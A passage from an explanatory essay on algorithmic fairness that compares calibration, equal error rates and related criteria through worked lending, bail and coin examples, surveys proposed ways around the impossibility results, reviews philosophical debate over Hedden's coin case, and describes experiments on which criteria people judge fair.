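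Congress banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, with support from both parties. Portland State University's *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a set of course notes, says that employers may not adjust test scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The notes add that the ban is open to interpretation, and one question is whether a machine learning score counts as a test. If it does, an American employer that equalized error rates by race in the way just described would break the law.

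The ban covers hiring and promotion, not loans or bail. Courts have also been wary of similar remedies that leave the scores unchanged. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven had acted illegally by throwing out test results to avoid a disparate impact. An employer may take such a race-conscious step only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable.

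### Keeping the scores calibrated

Group-specific cut-offs change the decisions but not the scores. Another approach is to keep the scores calibrated and see how equal the error rates can still be made. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that one kind of error can be equalised across groups, but usually only by throwing away information.

They measure errors by average scores, as Kleinberg and colleagues did. Suppose the bank wants repayers to have the same average score in both groups, and the averages are now 0.32 in Group A and 0.24 in Group B. For a calibrated score, the average among repayers falls only when prediction improves. If the bank already has the best scores it can get, it can't lower Group A's average, so it has to raise Group B's by making predictions worse for that group.

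Pleiss and colleagues do this by withholding scores at random. For a share α of Group B, chosen by lot, the bank replaces the score with the group's base rate, 0.32. The scores stay calibrated, because 32% of a random sample of the group will default. The share needed is

α = (target average − current average) / (base rate − current average).

For the bank, the target happens to equal Group B's base rate, so α is 1 and the bank would have to give every applicant in Group B the same score. With a better model that gave only scores of 0.1 and 0.9, the averages would start at 0.18 and 0.13, and α would be about a quarter.

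Every calibrated score that meets the target has the same average errors as the lottery, because calibration ties the average score of repayers to the average score of defaulters. Once the bank sets one, the other is set too. A cleverer method could only spread the errors more evenly within Group B. Pleiss and colleagues also prove that calibrated scores can't equalize two different kinds of error between groups, or two different weightings of them, unless prediction is perfect.

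Even the lottery cannot always close the gap between groups. Suppose a calibrated score for Broward County averages 0.42 among Black defendants with no new arrest and 0.26 among white ones. Replacing every white defendant's score with the white base rate would raise the white average only to 0.39, still below 0.42. Pleiss and colleagues found the method infeasible on the real COMPAS data for this reason. On income data, it stopped the model underestimating one sex more than the other, but widened the gap in overestimation. On heart disease data, it did little harm because the weighted errors for middle-aged people and seniors were already nearly equal.

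They conclude that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to settle for a weakened version of both. For COMPAS, they recommend better data or more informative features for Black defendants, which would reduce the disparity without making anyone's predictions worse.

In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) require the scores to be calibrated but the error rates to be equal only for decisions made at one known cut-off. Both conditions can then be met. In the table above, suppose the bank gives everyone a new score equal to the default rate of the people in their group who got the same decision. In Group A, flagged applicants get 0.80 and the rest 0.35; in Group B, flagged applicants get 0.65 and the rest 0.20. These scores are calibrated, and a cut-off of 0.5 for everyone produces exactly the decisions in the table, with an FPR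 of 13.5% and an FNR of 46% in both groups.

The PPV still differs, at 80% in Group A and 65% in the other group, as Chouldechova's equation requires. Among both flagged and unflagged applicants, those in Group A are therefore more likely to default. Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge this. The bank has also hidden information from its own loan officers, since about a third of the Group A applicants who used to score 0.8 now score 0.35.

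The method works only if, in each group, the flagged people have a default rate at or above the cut-off and the others have a default rate below it. Otherwise no calibrated score could put them on the right sides of the cut-off. For example, if the bank lost six times as much on a bad loan as it earned on a good one, it would refuse anyone whose risk of default was above one in seven, or about 14%. The unflagged applicants in Group A default at a rate of 35%, so the method would fail. More generally, when one error is much worse than the other, the only solutions left flag almost everybody or almost nobody. More informative data make a solution easier to find.

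Reich and Vijaykumar's algorithm first picks the equal error rates that give the decision-maker the smallest loss. It then finds the most accurate calibrated scores that produce those rates, changing some people's scores at random. Applied to the Broward County data with a cut-off of 0.54, it removed the racial gap in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues had failed on COMPAS because they wanted equal average scores, which are harder to achieve than equal error rates at one cut-off.

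A second test used a US household survey to predict who would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills. It equalized one error rate, so that people who would pay had the same chance of a loan whatever their education.

| Method | Reliable payers approved, more educated | Reliable payers approved, less educated | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate scores | 79.5% | 66.1% | 0.517 |
| Equal approval of reliable payers, calibrated scores | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0.532 |
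| Sensitive features left out | 60.3% | 51.8% | 0.591 |

Leaving out sensitive features, which lenders often do in the name of fairness, was worse for reliable payers in both groups and for the lender. The correction did much better, but it took loans away from some reliable payers with more education.

Error rates that are equal at one cut-off may differ at another. The algorithm can keep them equal across a range of cut-offs by giving nobody a score within that range, but this makes the scores less accurate.

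### Accepting rates that are nearly equal

Few organizations need error rates to match exactly. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that the impossibility theorem is much less restrictive if we accept differences of a few percentage points.

They have an exact formula for a version of the problem that uses accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, in place of the PPV. If the base rates differ by g and each measure may differ by up to t, the share of all combinations of FPR and FNR that are possible is

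4t/g − 4t²/g²,

as long as g is at least 2t. For a gap of 12 percentage points, as in Broward County, a tolerance of 5 points allows 97% of combinations and a tolerance of 1 point allows 31%. This sounds better than it is, because two groups can have equal accuracy while the model makes very different kinds of mistakes in each.

For the PPV, Bell and colleagues had a computer count the possible combinations of rates in steps of one percentage point. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many solutions for base rates up to 20 points apart, especially when both rates were near 50%.

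Chouldechova's equation can be used to estimate how close COMPAS could have come to keeping the differences in PPV, FNR and FPR within 5 points. Suppose a tool of similar quality had a PPV of 64% for Black defendants and 59% for white ones, and FNRs of 40% and 35%. The FPRs would be about 36% and 29%, a difference slightly above the tolerance. If the tool flagged fewer people and had FNRs of 62% and 57%, the FPRs would be about 23% and 19%, and all three differences would be within the tolerance. Bell and colleagues similarly find that solutions are easier to come by when an organization can select only a few people. In this example, however, flagging fewer people means that the court misses about 60% of those who are later rearrested.

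Bell and colleagues then looked for solutions in five real datasets, on subjects such as school exams, loans and diabetes. For 32 combinations of an outcome and a protected trait, they checked whether a model could select any set of people that gave nearly equal FPR, FNR and PPV across groups. They found such a set for 29 of the 32 combinations. Two of the three failures came from Ukrainian exam results where the outcome was rare, and in one of those the base rates differed by only 6.4 points.

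The search for these sets used everybody's true outcome, which isn't available to a real model. The experiment therefore shows that fair selections exist among the people in the data, but not that anyone could find them from the information available beforehand. Bell and colleagues leave that problem open. They also note that dividing people by both race and sex tends to widen the differences in base rates, which leaves fewer solutions.

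A tolerance in percentage points can also hide a large relative difference. FPRs of 1% and 6% pass a 5-point test, but innocent people in the second group are six times as likely to be flagged. Bell and colleagues advise organizations to agree on the tolerance in advance with the people affected, which is sensible because a tolerance chosen afterwards can be made to fit almost any result.

Zehlike and colleagues propose a compromise between three conditions: average scores that match each group's base rate, balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class. Their algorithm computes a set of adjusted scores for each condition, then moves the scores to a point between the three sets according to weights the user chooses. Zehlike and colleagues argue that this suits the law, which forbids discrimination without naming a preferred measure and often requires courts to balance conflicting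 rights. In general, though, the result satisfies none of the conditions exactly, and the algorithm doesn't determine which weights are fair.

### Changing what follows from a decision

All of these methods take the base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) considers situations, such as tax compliance, in which people choose their behaviour partly because of how an algorithm will classify them. If rewards and penalties can make the groups' base rates equal, the conflict between equal error rates and predictive parity disappears.

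In their model, a positive label means that a person complied, and a positive decision is favourable, such as being spared an audit. Compliance costs a person c, which varies from one person to the next and is negative for people who would rather comply anyway. A favourable decision is worth r. If compliant people get it with probability T and others with probability F, a person complies when

c ≤ r(T − F).

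The designer first equalizes T and F across groups, using the randomization described above. These rates don't depend on how many people comply. The designer then sets r separately for each group so that the same share of each complies. Because the groups now have equal error rates and equal base rates, their PPVs are equal too.

For example, suppose a tax office spares 80% of compliant people and 40% of the others. In one group, the cost of complying follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the other, the average is 1. If nothing depended on the decision, 50% of the first group and 16% of the second would comply. To raise the second group's rate to 50%, the office has to make a favourable decision worth 2.5 units more to people in that group, because 2.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 1. The PPV is then 67% in both groups.

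The drawback is that the same decision has different consequences for different groups. The difference in rewards also has to grow as the algorithm gets worse at telling people apart. With probabilities of 50% and 40%, it would have to be 10 units instead of 2.5. Penn and Patty point out that income-scaled fines and means-tested benefits already treat people differently in this way. But a fine that depended on race would be much harder to defend, and the law on disparate treatment would be an obstacle.

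Unequal rewards are unavoidable when compliance is harder for one group across the board, as in this example. In other cases the same reward can work for both groups. Suppose the first group's costs still average 0 but have a standard deviation of 2. A reward of 5 units for everyone would then bring compliance to 84% in both groups. But if the second group's average cost were −1 instead of 1, the only shared reward that would equalize compliance would be negative. The office would have to punish compliance, which would fall from 50% and 84% to 16% in both groups. This would satisfy all the statistical criteria, but everybody except perhaps the tax evaders would be worse off.

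Penn and Patty present their mechanism as proof that a solution exists, not as a recommendation. It requires people to know how the algorithm will treat them and to be able to respond, so it does not apply to a medical diagnosis or to crimes already committed. A designer would also need to know how burdensome compliance is for each group, which is hard to measure.

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021), Ben Green questions the focus on the algorithm and argues that the conflict looks inescapable because researchers analyse one decision in isolation. Green contrasts this approach, called formal algorithmic fairness, with substantive fairness, which also considers the inequalities that produced the different base rates and how the decision affects people's lives. On this view, reformers should try to reduce those inequalities, or make the decision less harmful, before they adjust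 the classifier.

The Broward County figures show what the second option could achieve. When a flag added 12 months to a sentence, Black defendants with no new arrest served about 2.6 months more on average than white ones. If a flag added one month, the difference would be about a week. If it instead led to a reminder about a court date or the offer of a job, defendants might prefer to be flagged. The error rates would stay the same in every case.

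This seems to me the most attractive proposal where it is available, but it requires powers that model builders rarely have.

Reducing inequality in arrests or employment takes years, but a county has to decide whom to release this week, so someone still has to choose a score and a cut-off until the institution changes. If detention does prevent some crimes, milder consequences would also allow some of those crimes to happen.

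### Why no checklist can certify fairness

An organization cannot settle the matter by agreeing on a long list of fairness criteria, with a tolerance for each. Smola and Smola prove that if the groups' data differ, a model that passes every criterion on a finite list will fail some other criterion. In their proof, a fairness criterion requires that some quantity computed from each person's data have the same average in both groups.

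To see how the proof works, suppose a lender knows only whether applicants are employees or self-employed, and whether they own a home.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who own a home | 40% | 30% |
| Employees who rent | 30% | 40% |
| Self-employed people who own a home | 20% | 10% |
| Self-employed people who rent | 10% | 20% |

If the lender approves all employees and nobody else, it approves 70% of each group and satisfies demographic parity. But the groups still differ by +10, −10, +10 and −10 percentage points in the four rows. A criterion holds when these differences, multiplied by its weights, add up to zero. Using the differences themselves as the weights gives a criterion that fails, because every term in the sum is then a positive square. Here, that criterion compares home ownership, which is 60% in Group A and 40% in Group B.

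The general proof does the same with data of any complexity. It represents the difference between the groups as a vector and each criterion as a direction. A criterion holds if its direction is at right angles to the difference. Unless the difference is zero, the criterion that points in the same direction as the difference fails, however many other criteria hold. Letting criteria hold only approximately doesn't remove the problem. If m criteria with directions at right angles to each other each hold to within ε, another one fails whenever the total difference is larger than √m × ε.

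The proof assumes two groups whose data differ, and a mathematical representation rich enough to detect any difference between them. It does not cover individual fairness or criteria based on causes. A finite list of criteria can also still certify something narrower. With only four types of applicant, three well-chosen comparisons would show that the groups were identical, and if people care only about combinations of d particular features, d criteria are enough. The result matters most for data with endless possible combinations. Even there, a short list can cover most of the difference. On the COMPAS data, what remained after the best two criteria was too small to measure.

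The larger problem is that the lender in the example fails the criterion because more people in Group A own homes. The lender ignores home ownership completely, so it is odd to call its decisions unfair for that reason. To count this failure against the lender, we would have to accept that a model can be certified as fair only if the two groups have identical data.

Requiring the data to look identical across groups is a poor standard of fairness. Groups can differ for harmless reasons, such as one being older on average. Even if the groups were identical, a lender that ignored group membership would pass every comparison between them while approving people by the first letter of their surname, or refusing the most reliable applicants in both groups. And where the data differ because of past injustice, making them look identical does not help the people who suffered it.

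Some developers try to transform people's data so that any model trained on them will be fair, but this can make the data useless. Smola and Smola prove that if base rates differ, and the transformed data have the same distribution in both groups, both overall and among people with the same label, then the data contain no information about the label. This happens for the same reason that demographic parity and equal error rates are incompatible.

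The fairness criteria can be partly satisfied together, and the unavoidable gaps are smaller than the theorem might suggest. For yes-or-no decisions, Smola and Smola show that the gap in selection rates plus the larger of the two error-rate gaps must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the rates at which the model flags positives and negatives. COMPAS flagged 63% of the defendants who were rearrested and 32% of the others, and the groups' base rates differed by 12 points. A tool that separated rearrested defendants from the others equally well in both groups would therefore need a sum of only about 3.6 points, compared with the actual sum of about 45.

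Smola and Smola want designers to choose criteria deliberately for each setting rather than wait for identical groups. They suggest that courts might prioritise equal error rates across groups, and that employers might prioritise selecting the same share of each group. Those suggestions may be right, but they are moral judgements that the proof does not support.

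## A thought experiment with coins: is any of the criteria required by fairness?

The theorems show which criteria conflict, but someone who thinks fairness never required a particular criterion can drop it without regret. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) argues that fairness does not require most of them. In his thought experiment with coins, a predictor treats everybody fairly but fails all of the usual tests except calibration. Other philosophers have replied that the case is too unlike lending or criminal justice to settle much, and some have also questioned calibration.

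### Two rooms of coins

Everyone in a population gets a coin at random. The coins are biased to different degrees, and each is stamped with its exact chance of landing heads. Everyone then goes to Room A or Room B, also at random. Each person will toss their coin once, and heads counts as a positive label. A predictor uses the stamped number as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

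In Room A, 12 people have coins stamped 0.75 and 8 have coins stamped 0.125. In Room B, 10 people have coins stamped 0.6 and 10 have coins stamped 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as the stamps imply.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10/20 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Calibrated | Yes | Yes |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
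| FPR | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| FNR | 1/10 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |
| PPV | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Share of tails predictions that are correct | 7/8 = 88% | 6/10 = 60% |
| FPR divided by FNR | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 4/20 = 20% | 8/20 = 40% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Each row below calibration shows a quantity that somebody has wanted to equalize across groups, and the rooms differ on all ten. Unequal base rates can't explain these differences, because the rooms have the same base rate.

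Yet it is hard to find anyone with a complaint. The predictor ignores which room people are in and relies on the one fact that matters about each coin. No other method could be expected to predict better. Hedden's argument then takes four steps:

1. If fairness requires a criterion, every fair predictor satisfies it.
2. The coin predictor is perfectly fair.
3. The coin predictor fails ten of the eleven criteria.
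4. So fairness requires none of those ten.

A single exception refutes a claim that something is always required, so the case doesn't have to be realistic. If the rooms were large, random assignment would almost never make them this different, but it could.

Hedden calls a predictor fair, in a narrow sense, if it is not unfair to individuals because of the group they belong to. A fair prediction can still lead to an unfair decision. One might object that predictions about coins are trivially fair because they affect nobody. Hedden answers that a belief can wrong someone even if it has no consequences, and that attaching prizes and penalties to the predictions would not make the predictor unfair.

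Calibration holds in the coin case, but one case doesn't show that fairness requires it. Hedden argues in its favor that if a score of 0.75 meant a 75% chance in one room and a 60% chance in the other, we would have to read the same score differently depending on the person's room. But Hedden says only that calibration is "perhaps" necessary. Fairness may require just that a score correspond to the same rate in both rooms, whatever that rate is.

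Calibration also has a drawback, since it can require a predictor to use group membership. Suppose the coins have no stamps, but we know that every coin in Room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in Room B a 30% chance. The only calibrated scores are then 0.1 for everyone in Room A and 0.3 for everyone in Room B. Hedden is inclined to accept this requirement and give up the idea that a fair predictor must ignore group membership. If the groups were races and the predictor were choosing job applicants, this would conflict with US law on disparate treatment.

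### Why one rule produces different error rates

With calibrated scores, we can calculate the expected errors from the scores alone. Each flagged person with score s adds 1 − s to the expected number of false positives, and each unflagged person with score s adds s to the expected number of false negatives. Room A therefore has 12 × 0.25 = 3 expected false positives and 8 × 0.125 = 1 expected false negative. Room B has 10 × 0.4 = 4 of each.

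Room B has more errors because its coins are closer to fair and so harder to predict. The cut-off treats the rooms identically, since anyone with a 0.6 coin gets a prediction of heads in either room. But the error rates average over everyone on each side of the cut-off, including people far from it, so two groups can have different error rates under one rule because risk is spread differently within them. This problem is called infra-marginality, and Hedden traces the idea to work by Ian Ayres on police searches.

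To equalize the error rates with as few mistakes as possible, the predictor would have to become less accurate for Room A. It would predict tails for 37% of the people there whose coins land heads three times in four, and heads for 30% of those whose coins land heads one time in eight. Mistakes in Room A would rise from 4 to 8, while those in Room B would stay at 8. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019) agree in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* that infra-marginality makes equal error rates a poor criterion.

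However, real scores are based on worse information than the stamps, which are as good as information can get. Suppose each room has 100 people and the same mix of coins, 60 stamped 0.75 and 40 stamped 0.125, but the stamps in Room B are smudged, so the predictor can only sort the people there into two halves. One half has 38 of the 0.75 coins and 12 of the 0.125 coins, so 60% of its people will get heads. The other half has 22 and 28, so 40% will. The predictor gives these halves scores of 0.6 and 0.4, which are calibrated, and every percentage and average in the table stays the same.

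Now the people in Room B have a complaint, at least if somebody could have cleaned the stamps. We can't distinguish this case from the original one by the statistics alone. Hedden could reply that the unfairness lies in the smudging, not in the unequal error rates, and that seems right. But then a developer can't excuse unequal error rates by pointing to infra-marginality without also showing that better data couldn't have been obtained.

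### Are people like coins?

*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) accepts that the coin predictor is fair but denies that it tells us much about tools like COMPAS. You can measure a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing that coin many times. COMPAS has to rely on what similar people did, because nobody can release the same defendant repeatedly to measure their chance of reoffending.

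They illustrate the difference with a car insurer that could base a customer's premium on the customer's own driving or on the accidents of people of a similar age and sex. In the second case, the customer pays for the behaviour of strangers. Many philosophers believe that people have a right to be treated as individuals, although other considerations can outweigh it. If so, predictions based on other people's data need a justification. Viganò and colleagues suggest that this might include sharing the harm from errors proportionately between groups. Equal error rates could then be necessary for most real predictions, though not for coins.

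The logic is sound, but it shows only that a criterion might be necessary, and Viganò and colleagues don't claim to know which one is. Their reply is also harder to apply to a second version of Hedden's case, which has no coins. In this version, people scored by any calibrated predictor of reoffending are sent to two rooms at random. The error rates may differ between the rooms, but the predictor treats nobody worse because of their room. If it learned from other people's records, everyone might have the complaint about being judged by strangers' behaviour, but people in both rooms would have it equally.

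A stronger reply is that the rooms are not like race. Nobody grew up poor or had more contact with the police because they were in Room B. Hedden acknowledges that race, by contrast, has been a basis of oppression and influences both how people behave and what their records contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes several arguments that start from this difference. In one, Grant points out that disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes. Someone in a poor neighbourhood who would repay a loan may have no way to prove it, which Grant calls "evidentiary unfairness". Lazar and Stone argue that it is unfair for a model to predict less accurately for a disadvantaged group when developers could fix this without unreasonably harming predictions for others.

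These philosophers reject the first step of Hedden's argument, at least as it applies to rooms. A requirement of fairness can depend on history, just as a duty to repay money depends on having borrowed it. This reply succeeds because the coin case can't refute a requirement that applies only to groups with a history of disadvantage.

Lazar and Stone's standard concerns avoidable inaccuracy, like that caused by the smudged stamps, so it doesn't make equal error rates a general requirement. A developer who had done everything reasonable to improve the predictions could meet it even if error rates still differed. Making predictions worse for the advantaged group would equalize the rates without helping anyone.

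### Unequal errors as a warning sign

Deborah Hellman makes a more modest claim for error rates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she looks at the balance between false positives and false negatives because it reflects a moral choice. A court has to decide how much worse it is to jail a harmless person than to release a dangerous one, and the answer should not depend on race. The FPR of COMPAS was 1.6 times its FNR for Black defendants but half its FNR for white defendants, so the balance between false alarms and missed reoffenders differed by race.

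But Hellman considers such a difference only suggestive of unfairness, because the balance also depends on the base rates. The coin case shows that the difference can have an innocent explanation even when the base rates are equal. The predictor there uses one cut-off for everybody, yet the ratio is 3 in one room and 1 in the other.

Hellman's position is compatible with every step of Hedden's argument, since Hedden allows that failing a criterion can be evidence of unfairness. They disagree about how strong that evidence is. For COMPAS, the gap in base rates accounts for some of the difference in error rates, but the published scores alone aren't enough to tell how much of the rest comes from poor information about one group. Such a difference is a good reason to investigate a tool, but it doesn't prove that the tool is unfair.

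The two sides of the COMPAS dispute also have a deeper disagreement about whom to compare. Both can say that they treat like cases alike, but supporters of equal error rates compare people with the same outcome, while supporters of calibration compare people with the same score. Comparing coins by outcome seems pointless because landing tails is pure luck. But staying out of trouble for two years is something a defendant does, and a defendant who did so might reasonably object that people of another race who also stayed out of trouble were less likely to be flagged as high risk.

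Loi and two co-authors propose a principle that makes this choice explicit: people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm. The principle supports equal error rates if the justification for detention is that a person would in fact reoffend, but not if it is the risk a judge can see at the time. Hedden's coin example doesn't show that the second answer is right for human conduct, even though it makes that answer look obvious.

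### Fair predictions and fair decisions

Beigang (2022) argues in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness* that researchers have been looking for one fairness criterion but need two. Predictions can be biased, and decisions based on unbiased predictions can still distribute something unfairly.

In one of Beigang's examples, a university predicts which applicants would succeed. The model scores anyone with a school grade of A or B at 0.8 and everyone else at 0.4, and the university admits people who score above 0.7. Two of the four applicants without dyslexia would succeed, and one of the four with dyslexia would. Those three people score 0.8 and the others 0.4, so the errors are the same for both groups. But the university admits half of one group and a quarter of the other. If dyslexia should not affect a person's chance of a place, the decision rule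 is unfair, and better predictions would not help, though a lower cut-off for dyslexic applicants might.

In another example, the predictions are at fault. A system decides whom to monitor for crime by giving each person a score of 0.2 or 0.8 based only on their neighbourhood. Half of the white people and half of the non-white people go on to commit a crime. Among those who don't, the average score is 0.2 for white people but 0.5 for non-white people, so Beigang calls the model biased. This verdict is convincing, but one can reach it without preferring equal error rates. In the high-scoring neighbourhood, the only white person commits a crime, compared with two of the three non-white people. The scores therefore fail calibration too, and Hedden could condemn the model for that.

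Beigang doesn't discuss the coins. Hedden shares Beigang's distinction between predictions and decisions, so it doesn't refute the coin argument, but it shows that little follows from that argument for a court or a bank. Beigang uses equal error rates in these examples to test predictions, and by that test the coin predictor would be unfair. Equal error rates make more sense as a test of decisions, where a false positive can deprive somebody of their liberty. Hedden answers that whether unequal errors harm a group depends on what the institution does with the predictions, so equality can't be required everywhere, which leaves room to require it in particular courts.

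Hedden wants institutions to fix unfairness where it arises. A city that charges drivers to enter at rush hour may burden poor commuters. It could exempt them, but Hedden thinks it would do better to keep the charge and cut taxes for people on low incomes. Similarly, a government could keep an accurate predictor and change the penalties or the social conditions around it. Hedden admits that this may be politically impossible, and that people who build predictors often have no power over those penalties or conditions. Then there may be good reason to change or abandon a predictor that is fair in itself.

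Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further, saying that the debate over whether algorithms can be made fair "misses the mark". We can learn little from an algorithm's statistics about what happens to people once an organization uses it. This is an objection more to the question behind the coin case than to Hedden's answer.

### Should average scores match base rates?

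Benjamin Eva accepts that predictions can be fair or unfair in themselves but proposes a different criterion, base rate tracking. It requires differences between groups' average scores to reflect differences between their base rates. According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, which builds on this proposal, Eva considers weak calibration insufficient for fairness. Weak calibration only requires a score to correspond to the same rate of the predicted outcome in every group.

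Scores can satisfy the weak form, with each score meaning the same in both groups, and still exaggerate the difference between the groups. Suppose that in both groups, 60% of people with a score of 0.8 default and 40% of people with a score of 0.2 do. If three-quarters of Group A and one-quarter of Group B score 0.8, and everyone else scores 0.2, the groups' average scores are 0.65 and 0.35. Their base rates are 55% and 45%, so the average scores differ by 30 percentage points when the default rates differ by 10.

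Base rate tracking rules this out, and the coin predictor satisfies it, with an average score of 0.5 in each room. So Hedden's case doesn't count against Eva's criterion either. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove that the criterion is strictly weaker than calibration, meaning that full calibration guarantees it but not the reverse. They also prove that it still conflicts with equal error rates in all but trivial cases, so replacing calibration with it doesn't avoid the impossibility result.

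Eva supports the criterion because it seems unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that airports screen everybody's bags, although passengers differ in risk, and people see this as fair. But an airport can decide to screen everyone without believing that they are equally dangerous, so the example doesn't refute Eva's claim, which is about predictions. The criterion is too weak on its own, however, because a bank could shuffle the scores at random within each group and still satisfy it.

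### Is calibration required?

In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) agree with Hedden that fairness doesn't always require equal error rates, but they argue that it doesn't always require calibration either. They count a practice as discriminatory only if, among other things, it makes one group worse off than another or expresses hostility or contempt. Whether miscalibrated scores do either depends on how people use them.

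In the first example, Ann and Bob use a film recommendation service that gives each film a score, which they read as the chance that they will like it. A film they like is worth 1 to them, a film they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. The expected value of watching is 2p − 1, where p is the true chance of liking the film, so they should watch whenever p is above 0.5. Ann's scores are correct, but Bob's are not, so he watches some films he will probably dislike and misses others he would probably enjoy. If the service gives men in general incorrect scores like Bob's, it makes them worse off than women.

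Equal error rates would not protect Bob. Suppose the service wrongly recommends films to men and women equally often, but men have about a 0.1 chance of liking them and women about a 0.4 chance. Each bad recommendation then leaves a man worse off by 0.8 on average and a woman by 0.2.

The second example is a judge who decides which prisoners to release. Loi and Heitz count only the harm to people who stay in prison even though they would not have reoffended. If the same share of harmless men and harmless women stay in prison, both groups suffer the same average harm, even if "high risk" means a different likelihood of reoffending for men than for women. They conclude that the lack of calibration discriminates against neither sex.

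This is a weaker argument against Hedden than it looks. The judge's yes-or-no classification can come from applying different cut-offs to a fully calibrated score. In that case the classification violates predictive parity, which Hedden already rejects as a requirement of fairness. Loi and Heitz reply that the classification affects defendants, not the score behind it. That is true, but it doesn't show that a miscalibrated score could be fair.

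In the coin example, if the predictor gave people in Room B scores of 0.55 and 0.45 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, it would no longer be calibrated but would still predict heads and tails for exactly the same people. Nobody in Room B would lose anything if only those predictions mattered, but people who used the scores to place bets could lose money. So Loi and Heitz seem right that the harm from miscalibration depends on how the scores are used, although Hedden could insist that the scores still treat people differently because of their room. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, adds that in ordinary hiring we don't assume that a lack of calibration is unfair bias, and sees little reason to judge algorithms differently.

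Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the argument for calibration, that it makes a score mean the same thing for everyone. The example is Emily, a 20-year-old white woman with a risk score of 8 out of 10. The tool is calibrated by race and by age, so 80% of white people and 80% of 20-year-olds with that score have the predicted outcome. But only 67.5% of women with that score have it, compared with 92.5% of men. Among 20-year-old white women with that score, the figure is 70%. A judge can't tell from calibration by race and age which of these numbers to use for Emily.

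Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Checking more groups makes the scores more accurate but can't remove the problem, because an imperfect tool always fails for some group, even if only the group of people it gets wrong. Hu adds that anyone who knew the right group for each person could look up that group's rate and would not need calibration to interpret the score.

Hedden's coins avoid the problem because the stamp contains everything relevant, so knowing the owner's age or sex adds nothing. Hu's objection therefore leaves Hedden's case against the other criteria intact, but it undermines the main reason for giving calibration a special status. Calibration is still useful because a failure by race shows that the scores are wrong for some people, although a tool that passes can be just as wrong about Emily.

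## Experiments that ask people which criterion is fair

Hedden's coin example and the replies to it rest on philosophers' judgements about imaginary cases. Several groups of computer scientists have asked members of the public which algorithms seem fair, with differing results. Participants in one experiment mostly favoured demographic parity. In two others, people leaned towards equal false positive rates or equal rates of both kinds of error. In a fourth, on loans, they liked a rule that doesn't compare groups.

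### Choosing the more discriminatory algorithm

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, registered two predictions before they ran their experiment, and both turned out wrong. They expected people to want equal false positive rates or equal false negative rates in criminal justice, because of the publicity about COMPAS. In medicine they expected people to want equal accuracy, because most subjects in medical research have been white men.

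The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. One hundred people judged algorithms that predict reoffending, and one hundred judged algorithms that predict skin cancer. Each participant saw up to 20 pairs of algorithms. For each pair, the screen showed ten imaginary people, with colours marking race and gender, along with each person's actual outcome and each algorithm's prediction. The participant then chose the algorithm that was more discriminatory and typed a reason.

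Here is an invented pair, simplified to race alone. There are five Black and five white defendants, and two in each group reoffended.

| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants flagged | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| White defendants flagged | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Black reoffenders missed | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| White reoffenders missed | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Correct predictions | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

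Someone who cares about demographic parity should call Algorithm 2 more discriminatory, because it flags three Black defendants and one white defendant. Someone who cares about equal false negative rates should call Algorithm 1 more discriminatory, because it catches every Black reoffender and no white ones.

One answer proves little, since people make mistakes and several criteria may point the same way. There were also 9,262 possible pairs, and simulations suggested that a random selection would take at least 600 of them to identify one person's criterion. So a program chose each new pair to separate the criteria that still fitted the participant's earlier answers. It began by giving a probability of 25% to each of four criteria: demographic parity, equal accuracy, predictive parity and equal FNRs. After every answer it updated these by Bayes' rule. Suppose a follower of demographic parity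 would choose Algorithm 2 with a probability of 80%, and followers of the other criteria with a probability of 40%. If the participant chooses Algorithm 2, the probability of demographic parity becomes

(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4) = 0.4.

Four such answers in a row would raise it to 84%. Srivastava and colleagues counted a participant as matched with a criterion when that criterion's probability ended above 80%. The table gives the share of participants matched with each criterion. It also includes a later run with 50 people per scenario and a different list of criteria.

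| | Crime | Skin cancer | Crime, later run | Skin cancer, later run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% | not tested | not tested |
| Equal accuracy | 0% | 3% | 0% | 28% |
| Predictive parity | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Equal FNRs | 4% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Equal FPRs | not tested | not tested | 32% | 18% |
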